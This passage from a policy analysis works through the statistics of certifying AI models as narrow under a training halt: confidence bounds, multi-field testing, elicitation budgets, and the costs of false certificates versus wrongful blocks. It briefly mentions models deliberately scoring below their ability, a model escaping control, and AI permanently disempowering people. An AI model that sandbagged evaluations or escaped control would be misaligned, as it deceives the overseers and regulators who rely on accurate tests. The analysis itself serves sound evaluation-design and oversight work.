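### Resolution near a low ceiling

If the threshold for certifying a model as narrow is a low, absolute maximum score, saturation at the top of the test is mostly harmless, because the certifier needs precision only near the threshold. A test on which general models all score 98% can still distinguish a protein model that scores 35% from one that scores 45%.

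Replacing a saturated test with a harder one can make scores even less useful to a certifier. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT and GPT-2, two early OpenAI models, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics test, although GPT-2 was much more capable. A certifier who adopted harder tests whenever researchers did could see near-zero scores from both harmless and worrying models.

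The certifier should keep the easier tests after AI companies lose interest in them. But old questions spread across the internet, and new models may learn the answers. If certification requires a score below a ceiling, models can then wrongly fail because they memorised answers that they can't put to other uses. Examiners can address this by writing new secret questions of the same difficulty and checking them on preserved models whose scores on the old questions they already know.

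Time horizons are also awkward for setting low thresholds. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with 26 models, without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. He found that difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Under a ten-minute ceiling, a small upgrade could take a model from well under the limit to well over it. A ceiling based on Fithian's estimates of difficulty for AI would work better than one based on human minutes.

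### How pegged lines inherit the frontier's problems

Pegged lines are less sensitive than fixed ones to a consistent error in a test's scale. METR's human times come from a limited number of people, who may have been unusually fast or slow. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a consistent error in these times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a fixed ceiling of four hours might really mean 1.7 hours or 9.2. If the error affects all models equally, it cancels out when a regulator divides one model's horizon by another's. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

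The disadvantage of pegging the threshold to the best model is that the regulator has to measure that model accurately, and the most capable models are the first that tests fail to measure well. If the ceiling were half the time horizon of Mythos Preview, it could be anywhere from about 4 to 27 hours. An applicant whose model has a ten-hour horizon might pass or fail because of uncertainty about someone else's model.

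Better training methods also make a ceiling pegged to the leading score rise faster. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the leading score rose by about 15 points a year. If the ceiling were set 30 points below the leading score, today's best general model would qualify as narrow in about two years at that pace, or four years at half that pace.

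On METR's scale it would happen much sooner. If the leading horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a ceiling set at half the leading horizon would admit today's best general model in 3.6 months. To keep that model out for three years, or ten doublings, the ceiling would have to be about a thousandth of the leading horizon. When the leading model can do a 40-hour task, the ceiling would be about two and a half minutes, a range where the time a task takes humans barely predicts how hard it is for AI.

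## How test error near the line decides who passes

On a test of 200 questions, the protein model's score of 35% is 70 right answers. Suppose one regulator sets the ceiling at 40% and certifies only models that the test shows to be below it. Another sets the ceiling at 30% and certifies any model that the test doesn't show to be above it. At the usual 95% confidence level, the first regulator refuses the protein model and the second certifies it. The regulator with the lower ceiling is more lenient here because 200 questions leave a good deal of doubt about the model's ability, and that regulator certifies when in doubt, while the other refuses.

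Some of the doubt about a score comes from the choice of questions, since the model might have done better or worse on a different 200. The rest comes from the model, because language models usually pick their words partly at random and may answer the same question differently next time. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for analysing AI tests, when a model is tested twice, its two scores can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models.

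### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

The upper confidence bound is the highest true success rate that fits the test result. Suppose a model gets 70 out of 200 answers right. At 95% confidence, its upper bound is about 41%, because a model with that true rate would get 70 or fewer right only 5% of the time. Its lower bound is about 29%, the true rate at which a model would get 70 or more right only 5% of the time.

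The rule "pass only if shown to be narrow" requires a model's upper bound to be below the ceiling. The protein model fails this rule because its upper bound is 41% and the regulator's ceiling is 40%. The rule "pass unless shown to be general" fails a model only if its lower bound is above the ceiling. The protein model passes this rule because its lower bound is 29%, just below the other regulator's 30% ceiling. If the test had 400 questions and the model again scored 35%, the bounds would be about 31% and 39%, so the first regulator would pass the model and the second would fail it.

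The next table applies both rules to a harder test, along with a third rule that uses the score without accounting for its uncertainty. The ceiling is 10%, and the test has 200 practical tasks in one field, such as writing working programs.

| Rule | Most successes a passing model can have | Chance of passing if the true rate is 5% | If it is 10% | If it is 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass only if shown to be narrow | 12 | 80% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
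| Pass if the score is 10% or below | 20 | 99.9% | 56% | 3% |
| Pass unless shown to be general | 27 | Almost 100% | 96% | 32% |

The choice of rule also affects how much testing a company wants. If examiners have to show that a model is general, a company with a borderline model gains from a small test. With only 20 tasks, the model could succeed on four and still pass, so a model with a true rate of 15% would pass 83% of the time instead of 32%. If the company has to show that its model is narrow, even a score of zero on 20 tasks isn't low enough to pass, so the company has a good reason to pay for a larger test.

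AI developers already lean towards the stricter rule for dangerous abilities, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they added safeguards to models whose danger they couldn't rule out. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, explains that small gains in test scores become harder to interpret near a threshold. Developers may therefore give more models a fuller review than need one, because missing a harmful ability is worse than running extra tests. A certifier can't simply copy this reasoning, because wrongly blocking a model does more harm than an extra review. The right level of confidence depends on how harmful each error is.

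### What a score of zero can prove

A model that fails every task may still be able to do some of them. If its true success rate is p, it fails all n tasks with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) A model that fails all 200 tasks in a test could therefore have a true success rate of up to 1.5%.

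The rule also sets a minimum test size. To show that a model is below a 10% ceiling, examiners need at least 29 tasks, and the model has to fail all of them. A 1% ceiling, which a regulator might want for attacks on computer networks, requires 299 tasks with no successes.

Drug regulators have the same problem with side effects that nobody has yet seen. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, they require companies to use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the risk. When a trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how many patients took part and how thoroughly the researchers looked. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients. If examiners gave a model 200 programming tasks without letting it run its code, the 1.5% limit would apply only to programming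 without running code.

### Twenty fields at once

The stricter rule becomes much harder to satisfy when it applies to many fields. Suppose examiners give a model 200 tasks in each of 20 outside fields. In every field, the ceiling is 10% and the model's true success rate is 5%. The model is narrow by a wide margin, so refusing to certify it would be a wrongful block.

The examiners first have to work out how many successes a model can have and still pass. A model with a true success rate of exactly 10% averages 20 successes in 200 tasks. It gets 12 or fewer 3.2% of the time and 13 or fewer 5.7% of the time. At 95% confidence the limit is therefore 12, because a limit of 13 would pass such a model more than 5% of the time.

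The 5% model averages ten successes, but luck moves that number up and down. It stays at 12 or below in a given field 79.65% of the time. To get its certificate it has to do so in all 20 fields. If the results are independent, the chance is 0.7965 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 1%. A larger test solves the problem:

| Tasks per field | Tasks in total | Most successes per field | Chance of passing one field | Chance of passing all 20 |
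|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4,000 | 12 | 79.6% | 1% |
| 500 | 10,000 | 38 | 99.5% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 84 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

Results in different fields may not be independent. If one awkward set of instructions lowered the model's scores in every field, a good result in one field would make a good result in another more likely. The chance of passing all 20 on the small test would then be between 1% and 80%.

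Testing 20 fields instead of one doesn't make a false certificate more likely. A model that is at or above the ceiling in just one field still has to pass that field, and its chance of doing so is at most 5%, however many other fields there are. The extra fields therefore add only wrongful blocks. They also add wrongful blocks under the lenient rule, but only for models close to the ceiling. Under that rule, a model with a true rate of exactly 10% in every field, which the ceiling permits, would pass all 20 about 41% of the time.

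Using fewer fields would help. With 200 tasks per field, the 5% model would pass all ten fields about 10% of the time, but all five fields about 32% of the time. If the examiners sorted the same 4,000 tasks into four broad fields of 1,000 each, it would almost always pass. But averages over broad fields can hide a strength, so a regulator who wants a detailed profile needs more tasks.

Those tasks can be expensive. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), a paper on error bars for small AI tests, cites an estimate of about $2 million for a set of 510 contracts labelled by law students and experienced attorneys. At that price per item, 4,000 tasks would cost about $16 million and 20,000 about $78 million. Most tasks for a narrow model should be far cheaper than legal work, but a university group with a protein model probably couldn't afford thousands of new tasks in fields it knows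 nothing about. The regulator could write them once and use them for many applicants, as long as they stayed secret.

A small team could also aim for a model far below the ceiling. A model with a true rate of 2% in every field passes all 20 fields more than 99% of the time with only 200 tasks per field. A rate that low may be realistic for a model that handles only molecular structures, but it is much less realistic for one trained on the ordinary text around protein papers.

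Testing in two rounds would save money without asking this of the developer. Examiners could start with 200 tasks in each field and give 1,000 new ones only in fields where the model had not yet passed. To keep the total risk for each field below 5%, they would use 97.5% confidence in each round. The 5% model would need the second round in about six fields, so it would almost always be certified after roughly 10,000 tasks instead of 20,000. The law would have to set out both rounds in advance, because if examiners let companies retake failed tests until they passed, a general model would eventually pass by luck.

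### How the formula changes the verdict

The limit of 12 successes comes from an exact calculation, but most AI researchers who report error bars use a simpler formula that works well only for large tests. Bowyer and colleagues checked this formula on simulated tests with known success rates. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. If a model fails every question, the formula gives an error of zero, as if the examiners were certain that the model could never succeed. Bowyer and colleagues recommend using either the Wilson interval, which is still approximate but more accurate, or a Bayesian method that starts from an assumption about which true rates are likely.

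The choice of formula matters a good deal in the 20-field example:

| Formula for the upper bound | Most successes in 200 | Chance that a model at exactly 10% passes one field | Chance that the 5% model passes all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 12 | 3.2% | 1% |
| Wilson | 13 | 5.7% | 6% |
| The usual one | 14 | 9.3% | 20% |

Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval because the exact interval is usually wider than necessary. A certifier might still choose the exact interval, since it is the only one of the three whose error rate never exceeds the stated 5%. A treaty should name the formula, because otherwise American and Chinese examiners who agreed on the ceiling, the tasks and the confidence level could still give opposite verdicts on a model with 13 successes.

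All three formulas assume that the tasks are independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined tests that ask several questions about the same passage of text. On one test, with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the true margin of error was three times what the simple formula gave, so the questions were about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. In the certificate example, suppose the 200 tasks in a field come in 20 groups of ten, and a model that can do one task in a group can do them all. The examiners then have only 20 separate pieces of evidence, and even a score of zero can't show that the model is below 10%. Miller's remedy is to widen the error bars according to how closely the answers within a group agree, but Bowyer and colleagues found that this too gives misleading results on small tests. Writing unrelated tasks from the start would be safer.

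Asking a model the same question several times takes less work than writing new questions, and it reduces the effect of randomness in the model's answers on its score. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, asking each question four times halves the variance of the score, as doubling the number of questions would. No number of repeats can reduce the variance below a third of its original value, because repeats don't remove the variance that comes from the choice of questions.

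Contamination, where a model has seen the test questions in training, can also decide a close case. If ten of the 200 tasks had leaked and the 5% model had memorised the answers, it would average between 19 and 20 successes and pass that field less than 1% of the time. In July 2026 NIST, the American standards institute, started a programme that reduces this risk by testing models on data their developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

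NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of its statistical advice, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on all similar questions. Accuracy on all similar questions is the better basis for a certificate, because a ban is meant to limit what models can do in the world rather than their scores on 200 particular questions. It takes more tasks to measure, and it needs wider error bars to allow for the choice of questions. A regulator could avoid much of this difficulty by defining a narrow model as one that scores 10% or less on a particular set of questions. That would make verdicts more predictable for a small team, but the certificate would cover only the model's performance on that set.

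### Best of many tries or typical performance

The calculations so far give a model one try at each task. Suppose two models each succeed on 5% of single tries. One always solves the same ten tasks out of 200 and never solves the others. The other has a 5% chance on every task each time it tries. If they get ten tries at each task and the best one counts, the first model still scores 5%, but the second scores about 40%. A 10% ceiling therefore means little unless the rule states how many tries a model gets.

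*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), a Google test, shows how far these measures can differ in real models. It has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. On the groups, they scored 100% when the best of four tries counted, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. The gap was far wider for weaker models, one of which scored nearly 99% on its best tries and 19% on consistency.

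Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five leading models had got wrong, so these gaps are probably larger than on an ordinary test. They wanted to know whether people can rely on a model, and the consistent score is right for that purpose. But a certifier usually wants to know the most a model can do, and the best of many tries is the more relevant score wherever users can check the results themselves. Someone who asks for code to break into a hospital's computers can run each attempt and keep the one that works, so a model that succeeds once in 20 tries may be quite useful to them. It would be less useful to someone who asks for a diagnosis, because they can't easily tell which of 20 answers is right.

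In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much extra tries and computing add to models' test scores. They gave six leading models five tests in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, and allowed up to 999 answers to each task. In half the runs, but not the others, the models learned whether each answer was right.

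Counting the best answer instead of the first raised scores on all five tests, from 1.11 times on very hard mathematics to 1.71 times on Humanity's Last Exam. On that exam, further answers added 25 points when models were told whether they were right and 9 points when they weren't. On the medical test, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, so counting their last answer would have understated their ability.

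The limit on how many tokens (short pieces of words) a model may read and write during a task mattered on some tests and not on others. Raising the limit from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added about 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam. Raising it from 16,000 to 10 million added 0.3 points on the medical test. A certifier who picked one limit for all 20 fields would therefore measure the model well in some and underestimate it in others.

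AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives examiners a way to check a score by plotting it against the number of tokens used. If the score is still rising when the test stops, it is only a lower limit on the model's ability. In the paper's hacking tests, models solved about 8% of tasks only after using 10 million tokens or more. Increasing the tokens from 2.5 million to 50 million raised the length of hacking task that one recent model could complete 80% of the time from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

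A confidence bound doesn't account for any of this. Suppose the 5% model got ten successes per field under a low token limit but would have got 30 under a higher one. The upper bound of about 8% would be too low, and extra tasks under the same limit would only make the examiners more confident in it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a paper on how academics report AI abilities, similarly argues that a claim about what a model can do is a claim about a test set-up unless it states how testers drew out the ability. A model may also score below its ability on purpose.

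Narrow models may be easier to test in this respect than the leading general ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that the two oldest models' scores on the hard mathematics test levelled off early, while newer models mostly kept improving as the limit rose. If weak models generally level off early, examiners could find a narrow model's highest score without setting the limit very high. They would still need to check the set-up, because a score can also level off when the tools or instructions are poor. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a flat curve in their results doesn't rule out larger gains with a different set-up.

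Checking all 20,000 tasks at a high limit of 5 million tokens each could use 100 billion tokens. Examiners could instead try a few dozen tasks per field at several limits, find where the score stops rising, and run the rest at that level. AISI is working on a similar idea called a minimum informative budget. The examiners would have to set the limit before the main test, using tasks that aren't in it. Otherwise a company could argue for whichever limit left its model with 12 successes instead of 13.

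## What a false certificate costs and what a wrongly blocked scientific model costs

A regulator who demands 95% confidence before certifying a model is following a convention. The regulator should accept much less doubt if one false certificate does as much harm as a thousand wrongful blocks than if it does as much harm as ten.

### When to certify in spite of doubt

Call the cost of a false certificate F and the cost of a wrongful block B, measured in the same unit, such as lives or dollars. Suppose that after testing a model the examiners put the probability that it is general at p. If they certify it, the expected cost is p × F. If they refuse, the expected cost is (1 − p) × B, because refusal does harm only if the model is narrow. They should therefore certify when pF is less than (1 − p)B, which rearranges to

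p < B / (F + B).

If the two errors are equally bad, the examiners should certify any model that is more likely to be narrow than general. If a false certificate is 99 times as bad as a wrongful block, they should certify a model only when the probability that it is general is below 1%. They don't have to measure how bad either error is on its own, because the threshold depends only on the ratio between them.

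The probability p depends on the test and on how many of the submitted models are general. Suppose 1,000 companies each submit one model, and 20 of the models are general. If the test blocks 95% of general models and certifies 90% of narrow ones, it blocks 19 of the general models and certifies one. It also certifies 882 of the 980 narrow models and blocks the other 98.

At an F/B of 500, the single false certificate does as much harm as 500 wrongful blocks. Adding the test's 98 wrongful blocks brings the total harm to the equivalent of 598. Certifying no models would block all 980 narrow ones, so the test is worth using. At an F/B of 1,000, the test's total rises to 1,098, and the regulator would do better to certify no models.

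One in 50 applicant models is general, compared with 1 in 883 of those that pass the test. If certifying a general model is 500 times as bad as blocking a narrow one, the regulator can accept a risk of up to 1 in 501, so a pass is good enough. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the regulator can accept only 1 in 1,001, so a model that passes is still slightly too likely to be general, even though the test is just as accurate. A pass stops being enough when the ratio exceeds 882, because the test passes 882 narrow models for each general one.

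Refusing every model is the best policy at 1,000 only if the regulator can't lower the ceiling. Suppose a lower ceiling would catch 99% of general models but clear only 60% of narrow ones. On average, it would let through 0.2 general models and block 392 narrow ones. The table gives the total cost of each policy, counted in wrongful blocks.

| F/B | Certify everyone | Original ceiling | Lower ceiling | Certify nobody |
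|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 101 | 393 | 980 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 198 | 412 | 980 |
| 500 | 10,000 | 598 | 492 | 980 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 1,098 | 592 | 980 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 5,098 | 1,392 | 980 |

The lower ceiling becomes the better of the two when a false certificate is about 370 times as bad as a wrongful block, and it remains better than certifying nobody until that ratio reaches 2,940. If a false certificate is only three times as bad, the regulator would do no worse by certifying everyone.

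When a false certificate does far more harm than wrongly blocking a narrow model, it is worth improving the test's ability to catch general models. The original test is worth using as long as a false certificate does no more than 882 times as much harm. Halving the share of general models it misses, from 5% to 2.5%, would raise that limit to 1,764, while halving the share of narrow models it blocks would raise it only to 931. This is a good argument for spending money on elicitation.

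The share of general models among the applicants matters too. If 100 of the 1,000 were general, the original test would wrongly certify five of them and clear 810 narrow models, so it would be worth using only if a false certificate were at most 162 times as bad as a wrongly blocked narrow model. Nobody knows this share in advance, and the exemption would affect it. Under a halt, a certificate might be the only lawful way to train a very large model, so companies that want a general one would have a strong reason to apply.

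### How bad a false certificate could be

Scher and colleagues separate disasters that humanity would probably survive from one that it might not. They put mass automation, war, cyberattacks and engineered pathogens in the first group, though any of these could be worse than anything in history. An AI system that could permanently disempower people belongs in the second, because nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. Past accidents are a poor guide to such a loss.

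They also have reason to worry about a false certificate even if the dangerous model never causes a catastrophe, because one such certificate could weaken the whole halt. Their treaty concentrates on preventing dangerous training and leaves people fairly free to use existing models. Once somebody has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would also have to control everyday use, which would be more invasive. A model that could automate AI research might also find training methods efficient enough to make up for the limits on chips.

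Even a tiny chance of extinction makes F large. Suppose a wrongful block causes ten deaths on average by delaying a treatment. If a falsely certified model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction, F is about 8,000 expected deaths, counting only people alive today, and the ratio is 800. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the ratio is 80,000, and the regulator should certify nobody under either ceiling. If it is 1 in 100 million, the ratio is 8, and the original ceiling works well.

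No experiment could show which of these probabilities is right. Someone who starts from extinction risk can make the rule support almost any policy by choosing the probability, so the formula shows what supporters and opponents of a strict exemption disagree about but doesn't settle their argument.

Expert opinion narrows the range only a little. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, from AI that outperforms people at every task. Most respondents gave a lower figure. The question also concerned AI as a whole, whereas a certifier needs to know the chance that one wrongly certified model would cause such an outcome. ITIF, which objects to the American bill because it would prevent medical and economic progress, would presumably choose a much lower ratio than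 MIRI.

Some false certificates are far worse than others. A model certified for proteins that turns out to be about as capable as GPT-4 would add little to existing dangers. Certifying a training run that produces something well beyond the models people already have would do much more harm. Suppose certifying 19 of the 20 general applicants would do as much harm as ten wrongful blocks each, and certifying the twentieth would do as much as 20,000. The average is about 1,010, but a regulator who applied that average to everyone would block hundreds of narrow models largely to keep out 19 fairly harmless general ones. Examining the largest training runs most closely would make more sense, because they are the most likely to produce the twentieth model.

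The harm from a false certificate also depends on whether the regulator can undo it. Suppose the harm from a general model would build up evenly over ten years, and inspectors discover the mistake after one. If the company has kept the weights on its own servers, revoking the certificate prevents nine-tenths of the harm. A false certificate that would have been 1,000 times as harmful as wrongly blocking a scientific model is then only 100 times as harmful, and at that ratio the original ceiling is clearly worth using. If the company has published the weights, the ratio stays at 1,000.

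However, revoking a certificate helps only when the harm is slow enough for somebody to notice in time. It does nothing about a model that escapes control in its first week. A wrongful block can also be permanent, if a small company runs out of money before it wins its appeal.

### The danger from a correctly certified biological model

F doesn't include the harm that people could do with a correctly certified protein model, such as by making a toxin. The regulator therefore also needs to compare the good a model does in its own field with the harm that people could do with it there. Suppose a protein model would save 100 lives a year, but would add 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people. The expected harm is 100 deaths a year, so the decision is close, however narrow the model is.

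Recent tests suggest that this danger overlaps with the danger from general models. *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes tests of a general model that OpenAI released to a limited set of organisations in June. OpenAI switched off its filters for biological requests so that SecureBio could see what the model could do. The model scored higher on three of four knowledge benchmarks than any model SecureBio had previously tested. It also did very well at practical tasks such as reproducing published biological AI tools and running protein-design workflows.

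If a general model can rebuild a published tool, controlling the tool alone achieves less. An attacker who can't get next year's protein model might ask a general assistant to reproduce last year's. The attacker would have to get past the filters, though, which SecureBio's testers did not.

Developers have begun to test specialised models for danger within their field. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) describes tests of biological danger for a life-science research model. The tests include troubleshooting virology experiments, predicting how the protein shells of the virus AAV will package, and screening coronaviruses for the ability to enter cells. The last two look more suitable for a certifier than the first, because a model that produces only molecular structures can't answer questions about a failed experiment but might still predict which virus infects a cell.

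OpenAI also assessed GPT-Rosalind-6 for cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, both well outside the life sciences, so one model went through both kinds of test a certifier would need. OpenAI includes "trust-based access" among its safeguards, so what customers may use depends partly on who they are.

### What restrictions have cost scientists

The closest precedent for B comes from American rules on dangerous pathogens. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, Congress tightened controls on "select agents", which are pathogens and toxins that someone might use as weapons. Laboratories had to register, and anyone who handled the agents had to pass a security check. A team led by Elizabeth Casman at Carnegie Mellon University compared how many research papers each million dollars of funding produced before and after 2002. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) reports the results.

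| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium (regulated) | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola virus (regulated) | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

Output per dollar also fell for *Klebsiella*, a bacterium the rules didn't cover, so something other than the rules was making research more expensive. Dividing the declines for anthrax and Ebola by the decline for *Klebsiella* leaves a 3.7-fold loss for anthrax and a 1.5-fold loss for Ebola.

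Even these figures probably overstate the effect of the rules. Morse points out that Casman's team didn't account for the kind of research laboratories were doing, the rising price of laboratory animals or the cost of working in high-security laboratories. Universities had also begun to charge more of their scientists' salaries to grants. Morse isn't neutral, having co-chaired the government committee that devised the framework for the original rules, but the objections are sound. Funding also rose after the attacks, and the total number of papers increased markedly. A field that suddenly receives much more money might well produce fewer papers for each extra dollar under any rules.

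The researchers' own accounts support the view that the rules did some of the damage. Grant reports in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that some told Casman that paperwork had doubled the time their work took, and that research money was going to security cameras, guards and walls. A virologist at an Army laboratory said that clearance to enter its highest-security area took about a month in 1998. By the time Grant wrote, new staff were waiting six to nine months for access to any containment laboratory. The Army had added its own rules, so the select-agent laws explain only part of that wait.

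Yet few of these scientists wanted the rules abolished. Morse cites a survey in which 93.4% of investigators thought the agents should be regulated.

Much of the burden fell on people who had permission to do the work. A certificate scheme would similarly burden the companies whose 882 narrow models pass, as well as those whose 98 it blocks. If each application costs a company one-twentieth as much as a wrongful block would, 1,000 applications add as much cost as 50 more wrongful blocks. The regulator could reduce that cost without changing the ceiling, for example by supplying the test questions.

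The benefit of the pathogen rules is even harder to measure. Laboratories filed 727 reports of losses and releases between 2004 and 2010, and none involved a theft. That could be because the rules deterred thieves or because there were very few thieves to deter. A certifier who had issued no known false certificates would have the same difficulty showing that the scheme was worthwhile.

### How much a blocked model would have contributed

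Some evidence suggests that large specialised models would be worth having. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes GPT-4b micro, a model for designing proteins. During its development, larger models trained on more data did predictably better on protein benchmarks. If this continues at larger sizes, a limit on training compute would make protein models worse than they could be, and the exemption could prevent that.

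But OpenAI also warns that tests run entirely on a computer are often of limited value for protein models, because a better score may not make the model more useful. Progress in biology is also limited by the pace of laboratory work. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) says this is why AI has advanced biology more slowly than mathematics or physics.

Suppose a drug takes eleven years to develop, including one year to design the molecule. A model that halves the design time makes the drug available six months sooner. If the drug saves 1,000 lives a year, about 500 more people die if the model is blocked. That is a serious loss, but it is much smaller than the total number of lives the drug will save, which supporters of an exemption might quote. If nobody would have found the drug without the model, that total is the correct measure of the loss.

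The loss from wrongly blocking a scientific model also depends on what scientists can use instead. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* announced that its general models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the laboratory results. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind five targets. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) showed signs of binding, with at least one success for every target.

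The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, reported a success rate of 19%. On those figures, a laboratory that wanted ten working proteins would have to test about 53 designs from RFdiffusion or 92 from GPT-6.2. If the choice were that simple, losing the specialised model would mean 39 extra tests. The comparison is rough, because success rates depend heavily on the targets and on how the laboratory measures binding.

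Specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences for GPT-6.2's designs and selected which ones to test. The experiment therefore suggests that a general model can take over one part of the work, but it doesn't show that biologists could do without specialised models. On another task, redesigning the parts of six small antibodies that attach to a target, 128 of 182 new sequences showed binding.

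OpenAI's unreleased models may be better still. On MotifBench, a computer test of designing proteins around a required feature, 43.7% of designs from OpenAI's latest internal model met the standard, compared with 27.8% for the specialised model RFdiffusion and slightly less for the public GPT-6.2. A halt could therefore come when the public general model is a little worse than the specialised one and the unreleased general model is considerably better. The value of a blocked protein model would then depend on which general model biologists were allowed to use.

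If a new protein model were wrongly blocked under the MIRI draft, scientists would lose only its improvement over the general and protein models already in use. That loss might be small in the first year, but it would probably grow the longer the halt lasted. General models would stop advancing, apart from any gains from better tools and prompts, while new protein models could keep improving under the exemption. The loss would be larger from the start under a law that also took the strongest general models out of use.

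The availability of general models also reduces the harm from some false certificates, because people who want to misuse a general model already have one. If it halves both F and B, their ratio stays the same, and so does the right ceiling. Opponents of the exemption who argue that blocking protein models is harmless because general models can replace them must also consider how the availability of general models affects F. The results cover only proteins, so they are no evidence that a general model could replace a specialised one for forecasting the weather or reading tumour scans.

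### Errors that drug regulators accept

Drug regulators have to choose between approving some drugs that don't work and rejecting some that do. The usual standard in American trials allows a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will pass, whatever disease it treats. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated which error rate would do patients the least harm overall. (The FDA is the Food and Drug Administration, which approves drugs in the United States.)

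They measured both errors by their effect on health, on a scale from 0 for no loss to 1 for death. An ineffective drug may still have side effects, and they put the harm from these at 0.07 for every disease. Rejecting an effective drug leaves patients with the disease, so they based the harm from that error on the disease's severity. They calculated severity by adding the deaths from a disease to the health its living patients lose through disability, then dividing by the number of people who had it or died of it.

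They assumed that half the drugs entering these trials work. They also counted the harm from the trial itself, since some participants take a useless drug and other patients wait longer for a good one. They then found the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected harm. The table covers six of their 25 diseases.

| Disease | Severity | Patients in each half of the trial | Chance of approving an ineffective drug | Chance of rejecting an effective drug |
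|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% | 1.2% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% | 1.3% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% | 1.5% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.1% | 1.6% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% | 1.8% |

For a patient with pancreatic cancer, taking a useless drug is about a tenth as bad as missing a good one, so the best trial would let through more than a quarter of useless drugs. The standard limit of 2.5% is much too strict for that disease and too lenient for prostate cancer. The later published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), puts the best limit at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

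The best trial for pancreatic cancer is also less than half as large as the one for prostate cancer, because delay does more harm when the disease is so severe. Delay from testing a medical AI model does similar harm, which a regulator could count.

But a certifier shouldn't borrow the error rates from the drug calculation, where the patients who might benefit from a drug also suffer its side effects. If a general model gets a certificate as a cancer model, people who will never have cancer share the danger. The severity of cancer makes a wrongful block worse without making a false certificate less harmful. The costs that Montazerhodjat and Lo used also give F/B ratios of only about 0.1 to 2, far below the hundreds or thousands that supporters of a halt have in mind.

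Drug regulators have been slow to move away from a standard error rate. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, discusses the FDA's new advice on trials that combine fresh results with earlier knowledge. The first approach the FDA proposes is still to calibrate such trials to the chance of approving an ineffective drug.

### Who pays, and which mistakes regulators notice

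*A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from the American free-market foundation FEE, argues that an FDA official who wants to avoid blame will reject too many drugs. If the FDA approves a bad drug, newspapers can write about the people who died, but the victims of its failure to approve a good one lie in an "invisible graveyard", because nobody can tell which patients the drug would have saved.

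After a well-publicised disaster, an AI certifier might be under the same pressure to refuse certificates. Before one, the pressure could easily be to grant them. A company whose protein model is blocked knows what it has lost and can hire lawyers. A false certificate may look like a success for years while the general model it covers does useful biology. The American officials who set limits on computer exports heard a lot from manufacturers, and they kept raising the limits.

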